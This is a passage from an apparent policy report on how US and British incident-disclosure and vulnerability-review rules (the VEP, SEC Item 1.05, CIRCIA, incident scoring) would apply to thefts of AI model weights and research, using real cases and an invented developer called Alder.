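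A clearinghouse helps get flaws repaired, while the VEP decides whether the government will disclose a flaw so that it can be repaired. The two could conflict if a company told the government about a flaw before telling the vendor. The flaw would meet the charter's threshold for review, which is that it be newly discovered and not publicly known, and an agency might want to use it. A company would be wise to ask who could see its submissions, and for what purposes, before reporting an unrepaired flaw.

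### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a method for digital signatures. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so publication carried little risk.

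Later findings did affect systems in use, and the company handled them differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and had since consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but supported a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should also withstand quantum computers.

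The first announcement had come from the government on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks that day to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. British officials confirmed that the discovery was real. But neither government nor companies named the affected standards, and Johnson (2026) called the whole disclosure "messy and confusing" in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

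People guessed at the missing details. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects posts in which he advised people to assume a problem with RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods for securing web connections. Joyce, who had left the government, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. The price of Bitcoin plunged, and one US official assured Caputo, Pantazi and Kay that "people don't need to hoard food" (*The world is not ending*, 2026).

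Soghoian reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-regarded cryptographic library, more carefully examined which algorithms the NSA had flagged in its guidance. He inferred that the secret discovery might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Whether or not he was right, a foreign intelligence service could have done the same analysis, because a warning detailed enough for defenders to follow also gives attackers an idea of where to look.

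It is harder to establish who decided what to withhold. Anthropic and OpenAI said they restricted the findings themselves, in consultation with the government. But the NSA had been involved for months. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Reuters' sources said that all three had paused, Anthropic from October and Google from November, in a story The Jerusalem Post carried as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

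The companies' joint statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to claim the decision about how this work proceeds and who sees it. There is some tension between these positions, but a company can doubt that a pause will help and still think the government should decide. The accounts suggest that the companies controlled the findings and that the NSA had great influence over what they did with them, though they do not show who would have prevailed in a disagreement.

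The public record shows no formal review of the decision to withhold, by the Equities Review Board or anyone else. The board may not have had jurisdiction. Soghoian thinks the VEP probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The VEP's procedure suits a product with one vendor who can repair it, but thousands of organisations build products on an encryption standard. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, is part of the Commerce Department, which would have represented it on the board. NIST said little publicly, and its short statement on 3 December named no affected algorithms.

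A review by several agencies would have been useful because the NSA's cybersecurity work conflicts here with its spying. Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew of these weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. Nobody without access to classified information can answer him. If the NSA's mathematicians had found the weaknesses before February 2010, the charter, even if it covered mathematics, would not have required the agency to submit them. The NSA did, however, use its December advisory to push people towards stronger methods, which would end any access it had gained through the weaknesses.

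The agency may soon have more power over such findings. According to The Jerusalem Post, it is considering requiring companies to give it a first look at significant AI-assisted code-breaking results, and requiring security clearances for people who do sensitive work of this kind. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Little of this is public, apart from the Commerce Department's suspension of two Anthropic models in June. VandeHei calls the government's approach smart and proactive, which it may be, and the NSA has expertise that other agencies lack. But under a first-look rule, an agency that might want to exploit a weakness would learn of it before the people who could protect against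 it, and would have no published deadline for telling them.

### From flaws to stolen models

Several features of the VEP would suit decisions about stolen AI models and research, starting with the written questions in its charter. A similar list would not have settled for OpenAI's executives whether the 2023 breach was a national security matter, but it could have required someone to write down how useful the stolen research would be to a rival laboratory.

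Using several agencies would help for a different reason, which is that each knows different things. In the hypothetical breach at Alder, where an intruder copied training code for a foreign intelligence service, the NSA might know who the buyer was. Commerce could estimate how many advanced chips the buyer's country had, and Energy, whose laboratories run supercomputers, could judge what someone could do with the code. If the agencies disagreed, a record of their reasons would let officials revisit the decision when new evidence arrived. The VEP's missing repair figures suggest that officials would have to keep following a theft after the decision, for instance by checking whether the stolen methods turned up in foreign models.

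The deadlines would need more change. Alder's intruder queried the unreleased model for nine days, and under the VEP's timetable the agencies might still have been exchanging objections when the intruder left. A board could reasonably take weeks to decide whether the theft was a national security matter, as long as the FBI and Alder's engineers did not wait for its decision before acting. The board would also have to hear from Alder, whereas the VEP does not include the vendor, which often does not know the discussion is happening.

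More basically, disclosure can do less about a stolen model than about a software flaw. When an agency discloses a flaw, the vendor can repair it, and attackers who already know about it gradually lose their advantage. The developer of a stolen model can warn others, perhaps through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), but the thief still has a copy that nobody can patch. Weaknesses in cryptography fall between these cases, because users can switch to stronger methods, but an adversary who has stored their old messages may still be able to read them later.

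The VEP also starts with vulnerabilities the government already knows about, and the White House can order an agency to submit them. A board modelled on the VEP could therefore have missed the 2023 breach at OpenAI, even if it had met every month that year.

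## The securities disclosure rule, where the Attorney General decides what can wait

If OpenAI had been a listed company and its 2023 breach had happened a year later, telling the staff and the board might not have been enough. The executives would have had to decide whether the breach was important to investors and, if so, publish an account of it within days. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has required this since 18 December 2023 under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which companies use to report major events between their regular reports.

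A company that judges a cybersecurity incident to be "material" has four business days to file a disclosure. The disclosure must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but can leave out technical details that would hamper repairs. The Attorney General can postpone the filing for reasons of national security or public safety. This exception requires a named official to quickly make a formal finding about a private company's incident.

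### Important to investors

The usual definition of "material" comes from the 1976 Supreme Court case *TSC Industries v. Northway*. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. There is no fixed dollar threshold for a loss to be material.

The definition of "material" covers national security only to the extent that investors care about it. A theft that gave a foreign army a useful model might not be material if the developer's sales and reputation stayed the same. A week-long payment system failure could easily be material, even if it were of no interest to an intelligence agency.

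Under the rule's own definition, an incident is an unauthorised occurrence on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), from SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, quotes this definition and criticises it as too broad. The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum would fit it. If a model breaks into somebody else's computer, that may not be an incident for its developer, although it could be one for the victim.

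The company has some control over when the four days begin, because they run from when it decides the incident is material, not from when it discovers the incident. It must decide "without unreasonable delay", which allows an investigation of several weeks.

### When the Attorney General can delay a filing

Under paragraph (c) of Item 1.05, a company may delay disclosure if the Attorney General finds that it "poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety" and tells the SEC so in writing. The Department of Justice (2023) explains in its guidelines that it mainly considers whether disclosing the incident would be dangerous, not whether the incident itself is. The department expects disclosure to be dangerous much less often than the incidents themselves, since a company can usually describe an incident in general terms without creating that danger.

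The guidelines list the situations in which a company might have grounds to ask for a delay:

- The attackers used a technique with no well-known defence, such as a flaw without a patch, and the news could lead to more attacks.
- The affected system holds information the government considers sensitive, and publicity would expose it to further intrusion.
- The company is repairing critical infrastructure or another critical system, and revealing that it knows about the intruder would undermine the repair.

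Government agencies may have reasons for delay that the company does not know about. Publicity might reveal a confidential source, warn a suspect whom the FBI is about to arrest, or disrupt repairs elsewhere that officials know about. In those cases an agency can propose the delay, but the company has to agree. The rule lets a company wait but does not let the Attorney General order it to keep quiet.

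Many federal contractors had hoped the exception would cover incidents connected with their defence work generally. According to the National Law Review, the guidelines largely ruled this out.

A company sends its request to the FBI, directly or through another agency. The request describes the incident, how the attackers are suspected to have got in, what data was affected, how far repairs have progressed and, if known, who the attackers are. The FBI also asks for the date, time and time zone of the company's decision that the incident was material. Wiley Connect's *SEC Cyber Reporting Mandates* warns that the FBI will not process a request unless the company makes it immediately after that decision. The Justice Department encourages companies to get in touch earlier, even before they have finished investigating. SEC staff have confirmed that doing so does not commit a company to calling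 the incident material, according to *FBI, DOJ and SEC Publish Guidance on Requesting Delayed Reporting*, by Breheny, Fox and colleagues.

The FBI checks its own records, consults other agencies and passes the request to the Justice Department with its assessment. A pending request does not extend the deadline, so the company must file if the Attorney General has not made a finding within the four business days.

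The first delay lasts up to 30 days from the date the filing was due. The Attorney General can add up to 30 more and then, in "extraordinary circumstances", a final period of up to 60. Paul, Weiss' *The DOJ, FBI Release Guidance Regarding New Form 8-K Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* notes that only national security, not public safety, can justify those last 60 days. After a total of 120 days, the SEC decides whether to allow more time. A delay can also cover only part of the filing, so a company might reveal when an incident happened but not yet how.

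The department claims "sole discretionary authority" over these findings. An agency that recommended a delay can object to a refusal and send more information if there is time, but the guidelines give the company no appeal.

### AT&T's 84 days

In April 2024 hackers copied records of the calls and texts of nearly all AT&T's wireless customers from a workspace the company kept on another firm's cloud platform. The records, mostly from May to October 2022, showed which numbers had been in contact and, in some cases, which cell site had carried the call. They did not include names or the content of messages. AT&T's *Form 8-K* (2024) gives most of the dates below, and the two deadlines follow from the rule.

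| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April | AT&T learns that someone claims to have copied its call logs |
| 6 May | AT&T apparently judges the incident material (its filing gives this as the date of the event reported) |
| 9 May | The Justice Department finds that a delay is warranted |
| 10 May | The filing would have been due |
| 5 June | The department makes a second finding |
| 9 July | The second delay ends, if both ran for the full 30 days |
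| 12 July | AT&T files, within the four business days allowed after a delay |

If the materiality decision was made on 6 May, the first finding came one business day before the disclosure deadline. The public learned of the theft 84 days after AT&T did, and the two delays account for about 60 of those days.

AT&T did not give the department's reasons, but it wrote that it was helping law enforcement arrest those involved and understood that at least one person had been caught. The delay may have been meant to protect a planned arrest. Call records can also reveal whom an investigator or informant has been phoning, so officials may have wanted time to recover the data before other criminals looked for it.

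AT&T filed the incident under the heading for material incidents but said it had not materially affected operations and was unlikely to affect the company's finances. A company can reasonably do both, since investors may care about customers' trust before any loss appears in the accounts, but AT&T did not say whether that was its reasoning. Senator Charles Grassley later wrote to the Justice Department about the breach and cited the two findings, so members of Congress can at least ask questions after a delay ends.

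### The theft of F5's source code

A 2025 theft from F5 resembles one that an AI developer might suffer. F5, a Seattle company, makes networking and security products widely used by government agencies and large companies. It reported in its *Form 8-K* (2025) that a state-backed intruder had had long-term access to its systems and had taken parts of its source code and information about vulnerabilities it had not yet disclosed. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) attributed the breach to China, citing people familiar with the matter.

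F5 learned of the intruder on 9 August. The Justice Department found that a delay was warranted on 12 September, and F5 filed on 15 October. If F5 and the department both kept to the rule's timetable, F5 judged the breach material no earlier than 8 September, a month after discovering it. In that case, the company's own inquiry took about as long as the official delay.

Officials still thought the theft was serious when F5 filed. That same day, CISA issued an emergency directive telling federal agencies to review their F5 products, as Senator Bill Cassidy recounted in a letter to the company. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reported that a senior US official warned of potentially "catastrophic" compromises. The thieves still had the code, but the government now wanted F5's customers to know about the theft. F5's shares fell 13.9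 percent over the next two trading days, according to *F5, Inc. (FFIV) Investigation* by Hagens Berman, a law firm looking for shareholders to represent.

### How often the department grants delays

When the SEC adopted the rule in July 2023, the securities lawyer Lynn (2023) expected companies to use the exception rarely. By June 2024 the Justice Department had granted delays "on a number of occasions", according to Matthew Olsen, who then ran its national security division and was responsible for the findings. Ervine (2024) noted in *Cybersecurity* that Olsen gave no figures.

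The number of delays is probably small. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* cites a count by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. In the two years after the SEC clarified the rule's scope in 2024, 29 companies reported a material incident under Item 1.05, and 50 reported one voluntarily under another heading. A company that gets a delay normally has to file under Item 1.05 eventually, so 29 is a rough ceiling on the delays that ended in that period. The number of requests the department refused is not public, so it is hard to tell how strictly it applies its test.

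### A grave theft can fail the test

Suppose Alder, the invented developer whose training code an intruder copied with a contractor's password, is a listed company. Alder decides on a Monday that the theft is material and asks for a delay, arguing that the code is vital to the country. The request is weak because the intruder used an ordinary password, so disclosing the theft would not teach anyone a new technique, and Alder has already closed the account. If the Justice Department declines the request or is still considering it on Friday, Alder must file that day, even if the code would be valuable to a foreign army.

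Suppose the FBI has traced the password to a broker working for a foreign intelligence service and plans to arrest him in three weeks. The FBI proposes delaying disclosure, Alder agrees, and the Attorney General grants the delay. Once the broker is in custody, that reason for the delay is gone, although the foreign service still has the code.

A much smaller theft might qualify for a delay. An intruder could steal only Alder's customer list, through an unknown flaw in remote-access software that thousands of hospitals also use. If investors would care about the theft, Alder would have to file a disclosure, which could lead other attackers to the flaw before the hospitals had a patch.

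The Attorney General's decision to grant or refuse a delay therefore doesn't establish how serious a theft is. Publicizing a theft of model weights might even help the country, because companies and agencies could prepare for attacks made with the stolen model.

### Which AI developers the rule covers

Alphabet, which owns Google, Meta and Microsoft are all listed companies. Anthropic (2026) filed a registration statement on 26 October for a Nasdaq listing, and Revell (2026), in *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO*, expected trading to begin before the end of the year. Item 1.05 applies to Anthropic from the day its registration takes effect, which had not happened when it filed. Until then, the company would still have to correct its prospectus if a theft made it materially misleading, and paragraph (c) does not allow it to delay that correction. OpenAI still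 appears to be privately held, and if so, the rule does not apply to it.

The same theft could have different legal results at different companies. Anthropic's business is its models. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company's core plan is to have AI help build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. An investor would surely want to know that a rival had copied the weights of its best model or the research behind the next one. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so its lawyers could argue in good faith that losing one model would not change an investor's view of the company. This rule would again allow OpenAI's executives to tell only the board and staff. But if the thief had taken OpenAI's weights from a Microsoft data centre, Microsoft would have to consider whether the incident was material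 to its own shareholders.

So the government would learn of some thefts of model weights through the rule, but which ones would depend on how each developer raises money and what else it sells. If the government classified the riskiest models, as Arnold proposes, a separate SEC rule on classified information would govern what a company could put in its filing.

### The campaign to repeal it

In May 2025 SIFMA and four banking associations asked the SEC to withdraw Item 1.05. SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking* argues that publishing an incident conflicts with confidential reports, such as the 72-hour report to CISA that CIRCIA will require, which are meant to protect critical infrastructure and warn other potential victims. It also says the "complex and narrow" delay mechanism interferes with incident response and police investigations. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had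 already raised similar concerns, as DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) observes. The associations repeated the request in April 2026, adding that companies already had to disclose material incidents under more general rules.

The objection about speed has some merit. A company dealing with an intruder has to write to the FBI as soon as it concludes that the incident is material, then prepare a public filing in case no answer comes. But AT&T and F5 both obtained delays, and their cases suggest that a company has weeks to talk to the FBI before it makes its materiality decision. The Justice Department also thinks that prompt disclosure often benefits national security as well as investors, since other possible victims can check their systems.

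In January, SEC chairman Paul Atkins opened a wider review of disclosure rules in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), with comments accepted until 13 April. *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), a proposal the SEC published in November, deals with executive pay. As of early December 2026, Item 1.05 remained in force, and the SEC had not announced any proposal to withdraw it. Repealing it would also remove paragraph (c), and listed companies would lose one of their reasons to call the FBI soon after a serious theft.

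## Critical infrastructure reporting, where the company reports and the government grades

If the SEC repealed its disclosure rule, the government might still learn of a serious theft from a confidential report. CIRCIA, the 2022 law on incidents at critical infrastructure companies, will require these reports from both listed and unlisted companies in sectors such as energy, health care and information technology. Congress passed it the year after a ransomware attack led the operator of the Colonial Pipeline to stop supplying fuel to much of the US east coast for several days. Under the Act, a company describes what happened on its systems, and federal officials judge how much it matters to the country. This division is sensible because each side mostly answers questions it is able to answer. But officials grade incidents largely by what stops working, and after a theft, an AI model still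 works for both its owner and the thief.

### What a company has to report

The U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022) sets out the main duties. A company must report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of when it "reasonably believes" the incident has occurred. If it pays a ransom, it must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too small to report otherwise. It must also send CISA any substantial new information until it can say that the incident is over and fully resolved.

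The National Law Review pointed out that the Act does not define "reasonable belief." When CISA proposed rules in 2024, it expected a company's preliminary analysis to take hours, not days. The SEC's four days start later, once a company has decided that an incident is important to investors. Neither deadline starts if nobody notices a theft.

The report covers the affected systems, the dates, the vulnerabilities used, the defences in place and the kinds of information taken. A company must also report what it knows about the intruder, but its duty to report does not depend on who the intruder was. Under CIRCIA, the OpenAI executives' belief that the 2023 hacker was a private person would go in the report but would not excuse the company from sending one.

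If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report an incident, it can ask the company for information. If it doesn't get an adequate answer within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce it.

### Protections for the company, and who else sees the report

A company that reports a theft has reason to worry about lawsuits, regulators and journalists. Under CIRCIA, nobody can sue a company for submitting a required report, use the report as evidence in court or obtain it through a freedom of information request. Reporting does not waive trade secret protection. Regulators generally cannot use information they learned only from a report to regulate the company, unless they accept CIRCIA reports in place of the reports they require themselves. CISA must also remove the victim's name before it shares information from required reports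 with infrastructure operators or the public.

These protections partly answer the objection that Arnold's proposal for classifying AI research might lead developers to hide breaches for fear of new restrictions. But they do not cover the underlying incident or answers given under subpoena, according to Frank Balonis, a security executive quoted in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). A regulator that learned of the theft from a newspaper could still act on it.

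CISA has to make each report available within 24 hours to the federal agencies that the President, or someone the President designates, considers appropriate. The Act also includes the agency responsible for the company's sector as a recipient, but for information technology that is CISA itself. So a report about stolen weights would reach the NSA or the Commerce Department's AI specialists quickly only if they had already been designated as recipients. Once the final rule takes effect, any federal agency that receives an incident report from a company will also have to give it to CISA within 24 hours.

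Agencies may use the reports only for listed purposes, including cybersecurity, identifying the source of a threat and prosecuting crimes that arise from the incident. An FBI investigation of the thief would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether an intelligence agency could use a report to estimate what a foreign laboratory might build with stolen research.

The reports would be worth stealing, since they describe defences and sometimes unrepaired flaws. The Act requires CISA to protect them at least to the federal standard for "moderate impact" systems, the middle of three levels. That may be too low for an account of how somebody copied a frontier model.

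### What counts as a substantial incident

Under the 2024 proposal, an incident is substantial if it leads to any one of four results:

- A substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the company's systems or networks. In plain terms, outsiders see what they should not, somebody alters data, or the system stops being usable.
- A serious effect on the safety and resilience of operational systems, such as the controls of a power plant.
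- A disruption of the company's business or industrial operations.
- Unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider, another outside host or the supply chain.

The affected computers do not have to be critical infrastructure themselves, as Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) explain in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*. If the rule covers the company, an intrusion into its research network can count as a reportable incident.

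The Act excludes events that threaten a system without compromising it. It also exempts good-faith intrusions made at the owner's specific request, such as security tests. Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic, under the company's programme for outside researchers, might have been exempt if a standing invitation counts as a specific request.

### A final rule that has not arrived

None of these duties binds private companies yet. CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for a final rule, then missed targets of May and September 2026. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, and it was still awaiting approval on 10 November. There was no sign of publication by early December. The review can take up to 90 days, or until 30 December.

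The draft final rule is not public, and the law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that it was unclear how much CISA had changed the rule. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Other organisations can report voluntarily, and in November CISA gave them a more detailed form, which includes a question about whether an insider was involved.

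Most of the objections concern the rule's breadth. Balonis put the number of organisations it would cover at about 316,000. King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024) cites CISA's estimates that the rule would cost over $2.6 billion by 2033 and produce more than 200,000 reports. Over ten years, that would average more than fifty reports a day, and CISA's staff would have to pick out any that involved a stolen model.

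CISA held public meetings on the proposal in June 2026. Many speakers wanted it to stop covering companies merely because of their size, and several warned that the definition of an incident would flood the agency with reports of little value. Fein and colleagues report that CISA promised no changes but repeatedly asked for specific wording and objective criteria. When speakers complained that a company knows little after 72 hours, CISA replied that the company could send what it had and add the rest later. CISA was more open to asking for less detail, because several speakers feared that collecting so much sensitive information in one place would create a security risk.

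Companies also object to reporting the same incident to several agencies. The Act excuses a company that already sends another agency substantially similar information on a similar schedule, if that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. But the 2024 proposal identified no existing requirement that would qualify. Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, as quoted in Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

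In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026), Jason Healey argues that policymakers should tie reporting rules to public purposes. One purpose of CIRCIA is to warn other likely victims, and 72 hours is a reasonable reporting deadline for that. A warning about the intruder's methods would help other AI developers too. But judging the loss of a model has a different purpose, and officials would need different facts, such as how far the model surpasses anything the thief could buy.

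### Whether an AI developer would have to report

The 2024 proposal covers companies in 16 critical infrastructure sectors that either are too large to count as small businesses or meet a sector-specific criterion. AI is not one of the 16 sectors. The closest is information technology, and a developer that sells models and coding tools to thousands of businesses would have trouble arguing that it belongs to no sector. Cooley's *CISA Opens Notice and Comment Process on CIRCIA Draft Regulations* warned that the proposal might cover companies that had never considered themselves critical infrastructure.

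The size test is easier. The Small Business Administration sets a threshold for each industry, in revenue or number of employees, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are far above them. If CISA dropped the size test, as many speakers asked in June, the rule would cover the developers only if they met a sector criterion. One criterion in the proposal covers companies that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government, so a developer with federal customers would probably still have to report.

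A research start-up might fall outside the rule even if it had worked out a training method that every larger developer would want. It could have 60 employees, billions of dollars from investors and no product. With so few staff and no sales, it would probably count as a small business, and without federal customers it might not meet any other criterion.

CISA could close this gap by naming AI developers as a category of their own. The Act tells it to consider how likely a foreign country is to target a company, the consequences for national security, and whether an intruder could disrupt critical infrastructure using what the company holds, including "sensitive cybersecurity vulnerability information or penetration testing tools". Congress wrote that phrase in 2022, but it fairly describes Claude Mythos Preview and the flaws it found.

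### A silent copy of the weights

Someone can steal a model's weights without disrupting the developer or its customers, because the developer keeps its own copy. The theft could still count as a substantial incident, because a loss of confidentiality is enough. Morrison Foerster's *CISA’s Very Broad Proposed Rule for “Critical Infrastructure” Entities* also describes the proposal as covering any incident that causes a substantial loss of confidentiality.

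For model weights, the developer's lawyers would have a weak argument if they replied that the definition refers to the confidentiality of a system or network, and that copying one file out of millions is not a substantial loss for the whole system. The Act requires CISA to consider the type, volume and sensitivity of the data, and the weights may be the most valuable file the company owns.

The argument is stronger for algorithmic insights. A hacker who reads a few messages about a new training method, as may have happened at OpenAI in 2023, has taken very little data. The company would have to recognise that the messages mattered before it had any reason to report the breach. If a researcher memorises the method and takes it to a rival, there may be no cyber incident to report. Companies would therefore probably report stolen weights under CIRCIA more reliably than stolen research.

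### How officials grade an incident

Congress copied the test for a significant incident into CIRCIA almost word for word from PPD-41, an Obama administration directive. The directive did not name an official to apply the test. Under CIRCIA, an incident is significant if the Secretary of Homeland Security "determines" that demonstrable harm to national security or another listed interest is likely.

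This comes close to the formal determination that the 2023 breach at OpenAI never received, but it has few consequences under the Act. CISA must review a significant incident and tell others how to prevent similar ones. The Act sets no deadline for the Secretary, doesn't require anyone to tell the company the result, and gives the company no appeal. Congressional leaders are to receive monthly briefings on the reports as a whole, including any gaps in intelligence.

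The Secretary can separately declare a significant incident, after consulting the National Cyber Director, when ordinary resources are unlikely to be enough. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, a declaration lets CISA coordinate help across agencies and draw on a recovery fund. This would be of little use after a quiet theft, because the victim has nothing to rebuild. The Secretary's power to declare an incident expires in November 2028. Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, reports that Cairncross is leaving, having lost favour as he clashed with other officials over AI security.

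Agencies use a common scale to describe how serious an incident is:

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | An unconfirmed or inconsequential event |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect national security, public health or safety, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence |
| 2 | Medium | May affect one of these |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on one of these |
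| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant effect on one of these |
| 5 | Emergency | An imminent threat to critical services on a wide scale, the stability of the national government or people's lives |

Incidents at level 3 or above count as significant under PPD-41. The scale also ranks attackers' aims, placing theft of sensitive information above financial crime but below shutting down an important service.

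CISA sets priorities among incidents with the National Cyber Incident Scoring System. An analyst answers questions in eight categories, and each answer has a score. The system multiplies each score by the weight of its category and adds the results to get a number from 0 to 100, according to *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*, a survey of how countries in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe classify incidents. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* say that a federal agency that reports an incident should get its rating within an hour. CISA also uses the system to assess incidents at private companies.

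Outsiders cannot reproduce the ratings. US-CERT's public *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* warns that its values are notional and that the government's own settings differ.

As far as is publicly known, all of this was still in force in early December 2026. The Trump administration has not published a replacement for PPD-41, despite its intention to review the directive. The plan that implements the directive is also under revision. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) was a draft for public comment, and it is unclear whether the government ever finished it. In November, CISA told its staff what senior officials need to know about major risks (DiMolfetta, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, 2026).

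### Grading a theft at Alder

In a worse theft at Alder, the invented developer, an intruder copies the complete weights of its best unreleased model over a weekend. No service fails, and nobody notices until Wednesday, when an engineer looks into an unusual volume of outgoing data. Alder reports the theft to CISA on Friday, before anyone knows who did it.

The categories below are the real ones, but the weights and scores are invented.

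| Category | Answer for Alder | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | No effect on services | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Observed activity | Intruder present, nothing damaged | 10% | 60 | 6 |
| Location of activity | Business network | 10% | 30 | 3 |
| Actor | Unknown | 10% | 40 | 4 |
| Information impact | Trade secrets taken | 15% | 50 | 7.5 |
| Recoverability | Not recoverable | 10% | 100 | 10 |
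| Cross-sector dependency | Few other sectors rely on Alder | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Potential impact | Small if Alder's services stopped | 15% | 20 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | **35.5** |

Suppose a criminal gang had instead locked Alder's servers for two days and taken nothing. Functional impact might score 80 and observed activity 100. Information impact would drop to 0, and recoverability would drop to 20 because Alder has backups. With the other answers unchanged, the total would be 40, so a two-day outage would rank above the permanent loss of the company's best model to an unknown thief. Different weights could reverse the order, but the questions would be no better suited to the theft.

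Functional impact fits model theft worst, since a careful thief avoids disturbing anything. Potential impact also fits poorly, because it estimates the effect on the country if the victim stopped providing its services. The danger from a stolen model comes from what the thief does with it, which could be serious even if the country could easily do without Alder's services. The location score rises as an intruder gets closer to industrial controls and safety systems, so the computers that store the weights score low.

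The information impact category covers the theft of trade secrets, but it rates stolen model weights the same as a stolen formula for industrial glue. No category covers whether the thief copied all the weights or has enough computers to run the model. The actor category depends on attribution. If the FBI later found that a foreign intelligence service was responsible, the actor score might rise to 100, but Alder's total would still be 41.5.

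Recoverability fits well, because Alder cannot get the copy back. That is a small part of the total, however.

An official who ignored the score and read the definitions of the six levels could reasonably put the same theft at level 3 or 4. If the model can find flaws in the software that runs power grids, harm to national security may well be likely. But the official would have to know what the model can do, and the Act does not require Alder to report this. A scale made for AI theft would have to include a question about the model's capabilities.

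### Defence contractors and the British categories

A Defense Department contract clause already requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. It covers about 72,000 contractors and subcontractors, according to Poireault. The clause protects sensitive but unclassified defence information, so the duty to report depends mainly on whose information the intruder could reach. The department can also ask the contractor for the evidence it needs to assess the damage, which would be useful after a theft of model weights. But if a thief copied a commercial model from a part of the network with no defence information or defence work on it, the developer might not have to report the theft under the clause.

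The government has proposed a similar duty for contractors of most other agencies. An earlier draft gave them eight hours to report and the current one gives 72, while the Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days, according to Starks (2026) in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*. An industry source told Starks that 72 hours was "largely a policy decision", the result of long discussion between government and industry.

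Britain's National Cyber Security Centre grades incidents in six categories, from an attack on an individual (category 6) to a national cyber emergency (category 1). It chooses the category mainly by who is harmed and how badly, without a numerical formula. The category also guides who leads the response. Ministers take charge of a category 1 incident while the centre coordinates the agencies, and the police handle most of the smallest cases.

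The theft at Alder would fit category 3, which includes a serious impact on a large organisation. Category 1 mentions national security, but it also requires severe economic or social consequences, or loss of life, and a stolen model may not have caused any of these by the time officials have to decide. The British centre has one advantage over CISA in judging such a case, because it is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. The people who grade an incident work for the same organisation as the people who might have intercepted the thief's messages.

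## Information-sharing bodies and the copying of models through public services

CISA and its British counterpart grade incidents that victims report to them. Companies also warn each other about attacks, which requires no grading. Many do so through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body, usually a non-profit, for companies in one sector. President Clinton called for such centres in a 1998 directive, and banks, hospitals, water utilities and technology companies now have them.

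### How a warning travels

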